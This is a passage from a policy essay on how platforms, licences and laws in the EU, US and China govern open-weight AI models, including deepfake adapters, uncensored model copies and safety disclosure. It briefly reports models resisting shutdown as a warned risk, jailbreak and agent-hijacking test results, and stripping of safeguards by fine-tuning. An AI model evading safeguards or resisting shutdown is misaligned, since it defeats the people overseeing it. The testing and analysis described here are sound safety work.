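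Licences influence people who want to avoid legal trouble. A bank's lawyers will read the Llama licence before the bank builds anything on the model, and may reject a use that its acceptable use policy forbids. This is useful, though banks were never the main concern. A licence can also help a hosting platform justify taking down a copy, which is much quicker than a lawsuit.

### Hugging Face's rules

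Hugging Face's content policy covers models as well as images and text. The company makes consent the policy's central value in *Announcing our new Community Policy*. The policy bans sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts, sexual content involving minors, and anything published without the consent of the people represented. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, users must take steps to reduce the risk before uploading anything that could help people make child abuse or terrorist material. Hugging Face can remove uploads and suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions.

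Hugging Face can also act case by case against risks that aren't on its list. It needs some discretion because nobody can foresee every harmful model, but this makes its decisions hard for outsiders to predict. 404 Media reported that the company had removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will inherit this discretion.

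Developers can restrict downloads by "gating" a model, which means that anyone who wants it must log in, share contact details and accept the terms. The developer can also approve each request by hand. Gating gives the developer a list of the people who downloaded the model directly, which it usually doesn't have. But anyone on the list can upload the files again without the gate, and people have done this with Llama.

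Hugging Face users can report a model by choosing a reason, such as a legal or ethical issue, and describing the problem. This opens a public discussion, according to the company's *Moderation* page. Others can then see the complaint and how the company responds, but a public report is a bad option for someone who has found a model that makes pornography of them. The company also accepts reports by email.

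Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious software. Some model files can contain program code that runs as soon as someone opens them, so an attacker can disguise a virus as a model. The company warns users about suspicious files and promotes a format called safetensors, which stores the weights without any code. The scans can miss malicious files, as they did with two models that the security company ReversingLabs described in February 2025. They also don't check what text or images a model can produce, so a model altered to produce abuse images can pass as clean.

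### Civitai and models of real people

Civitai specialises in image models. Many of its uploads are adapters, small files that change what a larger model draws and that people can make cheaply from photos of one person. Oxford researchers found 34,439 models on the site tagged "Celebrity", with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022 (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, *Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025). Some of the people imitated were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also labelled about 2,000 such models on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, and 96% imitated women. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found a similar number of such models on Civitai and notes that the site has no control over a model after someone downloads it.

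Civitai banned explicit pictures of real people on its site but allowed models that imitated them. Uploaders could therefore advertise a model with innocent pictures, and people who downloaded it could use it to make explicit ones. Hugging Face already had a stricter rule that required consent. Among the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined, 11% on Civitai imitated real people, compared with 0.28% on Hugging Face. For the newer Flux models, the shares were 35% and 14.5%. Hugging Face's rule and the sites' different users probably each explain part of the difference. On Civitai, the researchers counted only adapters, which exaggerates the gap because most models of real people are adapters.

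In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, a change that 404 Media attributed to pressure from payment processors. The processors didn't need to prove that anyone had broken a licence or a law, because Civitai needed to take payments every day and the threat of losing them was enough. This worked faster than years of criticism, but it is an uncomfortable way to make rules. Payment companies aren't accountable to the women in the pictures or the developers of the models, and they could put the same pressure on a site over lawful and harmless material.

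Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed models of real people. Its users organised on the chat service Discord, copied thousands of the models and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, whose rules already forbade them. Someone also built a tool to search for them. Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 such models on Hugging Face in December 2024, though they had looked only at Stable Diffusion and Flux variants that people were using.

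Journalists then tested how well Hugging Face enforced its policy. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the models were still up more than a week after the first press report. One of them made sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. After Transformer sent a list of addresses, Hugging Face removed some models but left others, and it did not ban the people who had uploaded the most. A spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify such content and invited people to report it, but she didn't say whether the company searched for it without being told.

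A year later, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing apps on Hugging Face. The researchers gave each model one plain request, to make an AI-generated person topless, and seven complied. They also audited Spaces, small apps that people use in a web browser through Hugging Face, and found that only 3% showed any sign of checking their output.

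The result for Spaces is harder to excuse because Hugging Face hosts these apps and could require filters on them. According to AI Forensics, there are 1.5 million Spaces. Hugging Face couldn't review each by hand, but it could start with the most popular image editors, or check that an app refuses a few obvious requests before listing it.

A rule about an uploader's intentions wouldn't solve this problem. GitHub bans projects designed for or promoting sexual images of people without their consent, and considers how people have configured and marketed a project. Such a rule should cover a tool advertised for undressing people in images, but it wouldn't cover a general image editor that does the same thing when a user asks.

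### Copies with their safeguards removed

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the largest published count of models with their safeguards removed. The researchers searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used a language model to sort the results. They found 3,471 altered models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Both figures count pages, and several pages can hold nearly the same weights.

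Mostly different people produce the altered originals and the compressed copies. More than a thousand accounts had published at least one altered original, and 61% of these accounts had published only one. Three accounts make 52% of the compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers. New altered originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after the release in late 2025 of a tool that automated the work.

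If an original model disappears, copies usually remain on other accounts and sites. Other people had made about 1,800 compressed copies of one account's 192 altered models. Hugging Face could reduce the supply noticeably by acting against the three largest copiers. One of them has since disappeared from the site along with its models, though it isn't clear who removed it. Anyone who had already downloaded its files could upload them again, as Civitai's users did.

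Hugging Face doesn't seem to regard removing a model's refusals as a breach in itself, since it openly lists thousands of models altered this way. Allowing them is reasonable, because security staff and novelists have legitimate uses for a model that doesn't refuse. The MIT and Apache licences also permit the alteration, and OpenRAIL-M restricts what people do with a model, not whether it refuses. 10a Labs found 1,643 GitHub projects that used or recommended such models and judged 25% of them explicitly malicious. It classed the rest as ambiguous, and many were general chatbots.

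A platform that wanted to remove only the dangerous copies would need to know what each could do. A copy's page looks much the same whether the refusals are missing from a small model that contains no useful information about weapons or a large one that contains a great deal. The original developer can judge the danger better if it tested its own model without safeguards before release. It could publicly recommend that platforms remove altered copies above a certain size or capability, but developers don't usually do so.

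### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Developers and platforms have had a few chances to withdraw harmful material after release. The best-documented case began with LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. It listed more than five billion web images with their captions, and the makers of Stable Diffusion trained their models on parts of it.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that LAION's dataset included known child abuse images. The researchers found more than 3,000 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media (2024). LAION took the dataset offline, but people who had already downloaded it still had the links, and the withdrawal did not change models already trained on the images.

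David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, asked people with training sets based on LAION-5B to delete or clean them. Fortune (2023) reported that he also wanted reputable platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, especially those that had no safeguards and were often used to make abusive images. The report itself recommended ending distribution "where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

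LAION spent eight months cleaning the dataset with help from Stanford and anti-abuse organisations in Canada and Britain, and reissued it at the end of August 2024. Thiel praised the improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most important of these. Stanford had identified it as the most popular model for making explicit images, and Runway had published it on Hugging Face in October 2022 while Stability AI was still holding it back. Runway removed its page on 29 August 2024, calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. The part of the statement that ABC News quotes does not mention child abuse. If the Stanford report was the reason for the removal, Runway missed a chance to tell others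 who had copies why they should delete them.

The removal broke programs that fetched the model from Runway's page, and users quickly found replacements. One user, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, posted a notice in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down* telling people to use another copy. Around the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Many of those downloads were probably automated, so the model probably had far fewer than three million users, but it was still easy to get.

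Runway had no right to demand the copies back, because the licence gives people an irrevocable right to share the model. Hugging Face could still have removed the copies from its site, but it chose to keep hosting at least one. If it had removed them all, determined users would have gone elsewhere, but the model would have been harder for everyone else to find, and many programs would have stopped installing it by default. Thiel proposed no more than this, and the proposal was realistic.

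Cleaning the dataset was more useful for future models than for existing ones. Even a model trained on clean data may be able to make abuse images by combining what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child abuse images. To prevent this, a developer has to decide before training what its model will learn about both subjects.

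### The child-safety principles

In April 2024, four months after the Stanford report, the child-protection charity Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human published principles on preventing AI-generated child abuse images. The first signatories included Meta, Google, Mistral, Stability AI and Civitai, as well as closed developers such as Anthropic. Hugging Face wasn't among them. The signatories agreed to keep abuse images out of their training data, test models before release for the ability to produce them, continue acting against misuse after release, and report on their progress.

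The promise about training data suits open developers best because it applies to every copy of the model. A developer can check its training images against lists of known abuse material and exclude pictures of children if the model is also trained on pornography.

A platform can more easily keep a promise to continue acting after release. Hawkins and colleagues describe an update in which Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for making child abuse images and was removing about 5 to 10 models a month. These self-reported figures don't show how many such models it missed, and a rise in blocked uploads could mean better detection or more attempts. But Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making photorealistic images of minors, which is some independent evidence that the rule was working.

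Civitai had a clear rule about children, backed by law, and almost nobody would defend the uploaders who broke it. But the site also hosted more than 34,000 models of real adults. It had no clear rule about those until payment companies insisted, so its moderators had little reason to look for them. A progress report would be more informative if it also gave the number of uploads checked, how long harmful models stayed up, how many times people downloaded them before removal, and what an outside tester found when searching the site.

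## Laws and government agreements that bind open developers

Civitai enforced its rule on images of children better than its rules on adults, partly because the law already forbade such images. Until recently no comparable law covered models that could help with hacking or weapons, so a developer could drop a safety promise whenever it liked. Governments can now make such promises binding in several ways. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for departing from it. The European Union lets companies sign a code of practice to show that they are obeying the law. China plans to require licences for sending some AI technology abroad. Some of these rules treat developers that publish their weights very differently, while others make no distinction.

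### The European exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including by offering it for download, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually qualifies as general-purpose if it can produce language, or images or video from text, and its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. This amount of computation is typical for a model with one billion parameters, so the Act covers nearly every well-known open-weight language model.

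The developer of such a model must normally write technical documentation for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model. It must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. A developer of an open-source model does not have to write either set of documentation or appoint a representative, but must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

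To get this exemption, the developer must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and may not charge for it. It must also publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The Act's wording, as quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May, does not mention training code, so a model can count as open-source under the Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

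The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or, like Meta's Llama licence, require very large companies to ask for permission. They allow narrow restrictions on safety grounds. Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to meet the licence condition. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters have an Apache or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones.

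The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The exemption stops there because it covers duties of transparency, according to the guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). Publishing the weights already gives outsiders much of the information that the documentation would contain, but it does not make a dangerous model safer. The Act's preamble adds that the authorities especially need early notice of models that a developer plans to publish, because problems are harder to fix after release.

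### One start-up below the threshold and one above

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. For models that use only part of their network at a time, they count only the active parameters.

Suppose a start-up in Lyon trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which is above the AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models and far below its threshold for systemic risk. If the company publishes the weights free of charge under Apache 2.0 and describes the architecture and how to use the model, it needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. The Act does not require it to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

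A second start-up trains a larger model, with 60 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be long before training ends. It can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop. Otherwise the start-up must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Releasing the model under Apache 2.0 does not exempt the start-up from the notification or these duties.

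The second company could have stayed below the threshold by training on 27 trillion tokens, which would hardly have changed what the model can do. A compute threshold is easy to apply but is a poor measure of danger. When a developer stops just short of it, the only remedy is the Commission's power to designate models.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way of meeting these duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. These developers must write a safety framework that says which risks they will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release.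 They must always assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

Under the Code, a developer has to guard a model's weights against theft only until it publishes them, and not at all if a more capable model is already available for download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Code recognises how hard it is to monitor misuse of an open model. The Code therefore encourages open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that will use the model.

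In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and ServiceNow as signatories, along with smaller open developers such as Black Forest Labs and Pleias. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The list did not include Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai or any other leading Chinese developer. Meta had refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation, according to Kroet (2025).

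A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act. TechInformed reports that it must show by other means that it meets its obligations, and the Commission decides whether those means are adequate. Companies that signed got a year of lenience, because until August 2026 the AI Office treated those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

Mistral, the best-known European open developer, had the most to change. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that it offered a framework for moderating what users type in, but no further testing of what its models could do. By signing, Mistral accepted that any model it trains with more than 10²⁵ operations needs a full safety framework. The framework must state in advance how Mistral will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and Mistral may have to publish a summary of it. The Commission can now ask Mistral to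 explain any departure from the framework.

### What the Commission can do, and to whom

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, though developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an open-weight model, a withdrawal or recall order can remove the official download page and may persuade European businesses to stop using the model, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

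People who modify a model rarely have duties of their own. The European Commission treats them as providers only if they use more than a third of the computing used to make the original. Even then, they normally have to document only their own changes, though duties on systemic risk may also apply, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

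The rule exempts thousands of small companies that adapt a model for customer service, but also nearly everyone who removes a model's safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* describes attacks on its models that used about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 550 billion in the original training. The attacks could have used about 600 times as much fine-tuning before crossing the Commission's threshold. Other laws may punish what such people do with the model, but the AI Act leaves the safety of altered copies almost entirely to the original developer.

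A developer can also try to keep its model out of Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives no rights to people or companies based in the EU, and Tencent has used similar terms for some of its Hunyuan models. Under the guidelines, a European business that still builds such a model into a product counts as the provider and takes on the duties. This protects the developer, but people in Europe can download the weights as easily as anyone else.

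### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on such a model before releasing it, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety framework and follow it, though they choose most of what it promises. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to comply with its own framework.

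The law does not exempt open models. It counts a model as deployed when its developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing weights. Among developers that publish some weights, OpenAI, Google and xAI almost certainly fall under the full duties, and Meta very probably does. Ai2 is far below the computing threshold. Whether the full duties apply to Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab depends on the size of their training runs, which they haven't made public.

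These companies mostly fall under SB 53 because of models they keep closed. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to its model card. Even if the chips had run at full 16-bit speed throughout, they would have performed about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the California threshold. OpenAI would not have to publish a report under SB 53 before releasing a similar model today.

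SB 53 also does not cover the Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) uses Epoch AI's estimates to put the training compute of the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. No released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ by 20 October 2026. The open-weight models with the most users are therefore outside SB 53, although the largest of them exceed the European threshold.

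New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, its main thresholds match California's, so it should cover much the same companies. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. It also sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

### Federal policy and the testing of Chinese models

The federal government has no comparable rule for open weights. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of very large models to report their safety tests, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The controls exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped them in May. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to release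 them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, though an executive order can't repeal them.

The American government's testing scheme covers Chinese open-weight models, contrary to some reports, but it does not give the government access to them before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing institute, gets such access through voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign, in August 2024. Neither Chinese nor American developers have to join, so Amodei's July proposal for compulsory testing would have been a real change.

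CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models, the Manhattan Institute reports. Software agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked. OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, resisted hijacking at least as well as any of DeepSeek's models, so publishing the weights was not the cause. CAISI also examined Kimi K3 with AISI in 2026, but neither test gave CAISI power over a release.

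### China's safety framework and draft export controls

China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly govern services offered to the public inside the country. Özcan and colleagues say they focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. A Chinese company that published model weights on Hugging Face for foreigners to download had few specific duties under these rules.

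In September 2026, TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns that the most powerful models may get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. The framework is guidance and carries no fines, but Chinese companies have reason to read it closely because regulators use the committee's standards. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 recommends that open developers work with open-source communities on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who is responsible for security.

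China's draft export controls would have legal force if adopted. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed.

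Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the draft. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and disguising it from detection, if that technology meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology for finding software vulnerabilities would need a licence. So would the weights, source code and architecture of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

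- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The parameter condition currently affects the most models. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and expects several other developers to pass that size with their next releases. It also notes that a company could design a model to stay just below the limit. The top-ten condition is vaguer. The draft names no ranking body, and the measures it lists range from safety to how often people use a model, so a fairly weak model could qualify by being popular.

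The ministries propose large exceptions to the licensing rule, which would otherwise threaten the whole Chinese practice of publishing weights. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, for example because its developer published the weights. For new open releases of restricted technology, the commerce ministry promises automatic licences that let exports proceed on registration, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state newspaper Global Times. Prohibited technology does not qualify for these licences, so a developer whose general-purpose model is very good at writing malicious code may be unsure which category the model is in.

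Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an API without a licence, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export. That makes hosted access from China the simplest option for a company with a very large model. Exporting may be nearly as simple if automatic licences are in fact granted automatically. Akin notes that the government has not released all the details.

Under a temporary rule in force since 16 October, companies must register before they license any of the listed technologies abroad, even though the export controls themselves are unfinished. On 22 October an account run by the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This suggests that officials want open releases to continue, though a state outlet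 was likely to publicise the cases that went smoothly.

These laws can apply quite differently to the same model. Suppose a company with less than $500 million in revenue trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, using 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and publishes the weights.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does the model cross the line? | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, on computing | None, because models with systemic risk get no exemption |
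| California's SB 53 | In force | No | None, because publishing counts as deployment |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No | No exemption |
| China's export controls, if the developer is Chinese | Draft, with registration already required | Yes, on parameters | Automatic licence proposed; no control once the weights are public |

### The Seoul commitments

Governments have also obtained promises from developers in several countries at once. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the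 risks below those thresholds.

The signatories included Meta, Mistral, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, xAI, the Emirati institute behind the Falcon models, and Z.ai (then called Zhipu). Nvidia and the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent did not sign. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent were among 17 companies that signed a separate set of safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry association.

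The Seoul text makes no exception for open weights, and its promise not to deploy is more demanding for an open developer, which can't withdraw a model after releasing its weights. But no court or regulator can enforce the promise. The commitments have mattered mainly as a template for later laws, since both the EU's Code and SB 53 require the kind of framework that companies first promised voluntarily in Seoul. The Paris summit did not add to these commitments. According to Özcan and colleagues, its declaration endorsed open-source AI for the public without discussing the risks of advanced models. The United States and Britain did not sign it.

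### Whether companies are following the law or their missions

Several recent safety policies closely fit the new rules, though companies usually credit their own values when they announce such policies. In December, four months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, DeepSeek posted a policy on "systemic" risks, which is the AI Act's term. The policy's four risk areas are nearly identical to the four that the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess.

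These similarities don't prove that DeepSeek wrote the policy for EU regulators, and DeepSeek has not signed the Code. Tse and colleagues show that the framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI covers almost the same four areas, so DeepSeek could have taken its categories from there. One can infer only that the policy would be useful if the Commission asked DeepSeek how it manages risk.

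Chinese law more likely influenced the companies that made their models worse at hacking. Ding and Anderson point to the export draft and to an early November announcement by the country's top economic planner that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. A model with weaker offensive abilities is less likely to fall into the draft's prohibited category, so companies that want to keep publishing weights have a clear reason to weaken those abilities.

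But that evidence consists of timing and incentives. None of the companies is known to have said it acted because of the draft, and Moonshot must have begun its filtering before the draft appeared. Companies and ministries may also have been reacting to the same events, such as the summer's autonomous cyberattacks. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, may simply have been stating his own view when he said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

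The clearest evidence that a company is acting voluntarily is a precaution that no law required. For example, OpenAI published its study of malicious fine-tuning in August 2025, before SB 53 became law, for a model that was probably below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. OpenAI may have wanted to protect its reputation as well as serve its mission, but legal requirements don't explain the study. DeepSeek and Tencent will likewise be doing more than complying with the law if they publish equally careful assessments of small models that no regulator asks about.

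None of these laws would make a company publish anything because its mission promises openness. They enforce only the cautious part of an open developer's mission, though China's draft makes publishing easier than other kinds of export. The Manhattan Institute, by contrast, proposes a duty to release models. American laboratories want antitrust protection so they can cooperate on security threats, and the institute proposes limiting it to those that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. That condition is essential because a laboratory that would lose its protection by missing a release date has a strong reason to want its model to pass.

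## What open developers have published and whether they kept their word

Most open-weight models fall below the size at which California or New York requires a published safety report, so outsiders depend on what developers choose to tell them. They can still check several things without access to a company's staff or servers:

- Whether the developer has published a safety framework, and whether it did so before it had finished the model it was judging.
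- Whether it published test results for that particular model, and whether people could read them when they could download the weights.
- Whether it named an outside tester who was free to publish the findings.
- Whether it named the person or committee that can stop a release.
- Whether it then did what it had promised.

Outsiders can check whether a developer kept a promise only if the promise was specific. They can't show that a company broke a promise to be "responsible", so a developer that has promised nothing specific has a clean record however it behaves.

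### The Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fullest comparison of companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmarks and news reports, and sent each company a survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts on AI research and policy then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, against an absolute standard for each grade. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas for an overall score, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

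| Company | Flagship model at the time | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, closed | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, closed | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, closed | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | C- |
| Meta | Muse Spark, closed | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- | D+ |
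| Z.ai | GLM-5, public weights | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max, probably hosted only | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- | D- |
| xAI | Grok 4.1, closed | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | V4, public weights | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3, public weights | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The table leaves out the grades for information sharing and for plans to control far more capable AI. On information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, while DeepSeek and Mistral each got a D-. On control plans, no company got higher than a D+.

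Anthropic is the only company here that publishes no weights, so the Index offers no simple comparison between open and closed developers. It's more useful to group the companies by flagship model. The three whose flagship had public weights average 0.56, and the other six average 1.63. The gap is large, but xAI, which had a closed flagship, scored below Z.ai, and Alibaba scored no higher than Z.ai.

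The grades for risk assessment are the most relevant to publishing weights. The institute's staff found no tests for biological or cyber risks in what DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had published about these models. Z.ai had reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding flaws in real software, but it presented the score as a measure of ability, not as part of a risk assessment. Z.ai did not say what score would have worried it, so outsiders can learn little from the score about how the company decided to publish.

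The leaders also did badly by the panel's standard. None of the nine had run a trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its tests. Few had made clear who can stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisers, and the panel couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement.

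### How much the grades can show

The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it has to take companies' statements as true. DeepSeek may well have tested its models for dangerous abilities, as an unnamed source told the South China Morning Post in 2025, but a panel can't give credit for tests it can't see. This may be fair from a user's point of view, since users can't rely on secret tests either. But an F for DeepSeek is much weaker evidence of carelessness than an F for a company whose published tests are poor.

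The experts also chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see where they disagreed. The 0.01-point difference between Z.ai and Alibaba isn't meaningful.

Some indicators disadvantage open developers, or companies that disagree with the institute. One is whether a company stops people from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which nobody who publishes weights can do reliably. The removal of safeguards is a real risk, but it follows from the decision to publish and doesn't show how carefully the company made that decision. Another indicator is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A third is whether it answered the institute's survey, which Z.ai did and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't. No indicator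 specifically covers how a company decides whether to publish weights, and the institute doesn't grade non-profits such as Ai2.

Changes between editions are hard to interpret too. In December 2025 all three Chinese companies got grades in the D range, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, and the panel praised China's compulsory labelling of AI content and reporting of incidents. By the summer DeepSeek had dropped to an F. But the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert, so the lower grade may not mean that DeepSeek had become less careful.

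### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models, about 1%, had results available by the time of release. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

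A disclosure counted only if it gave a specific finding about a named model, for example on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous abilities. A statement that the company had tested the model for safety wasn't enough. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that the researchers read model cards, release notes and technical reports, and did not apply a flagship's results to its smaller versions. The list included 116 research models and 741 meant for products.

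These rules make the percentage look worse than many readers would expect. If a company publishes a thorough safety report on its flagship and releases eleven smaller versions without one, it has disclosed results for one model in twelve, or about 8%. Many of the models are also old and too weak to be dangerous. SemiAnalysis warns against using the percentages to rank companies, because companies divide their models into versions and sizes differently. It gave no figure for American companies, which also release many small models, so the count can't show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones. The count also includes both open-weight and closed models, though the researchers recorded whether each model's weights were public.

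Two of the findings are more reliable than the headline finding. Of the 31 models with results, 22 got them only after release, which is too late for outsiders to object if the model is open-weight. The second finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering all of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and this is true however small models are counted. Since the count ended, Moonshot has published a cyber score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent has summarised cyber and biology tests of Hy4. Disclosure therefore seems to be improving, though neither company has covered all three risks.

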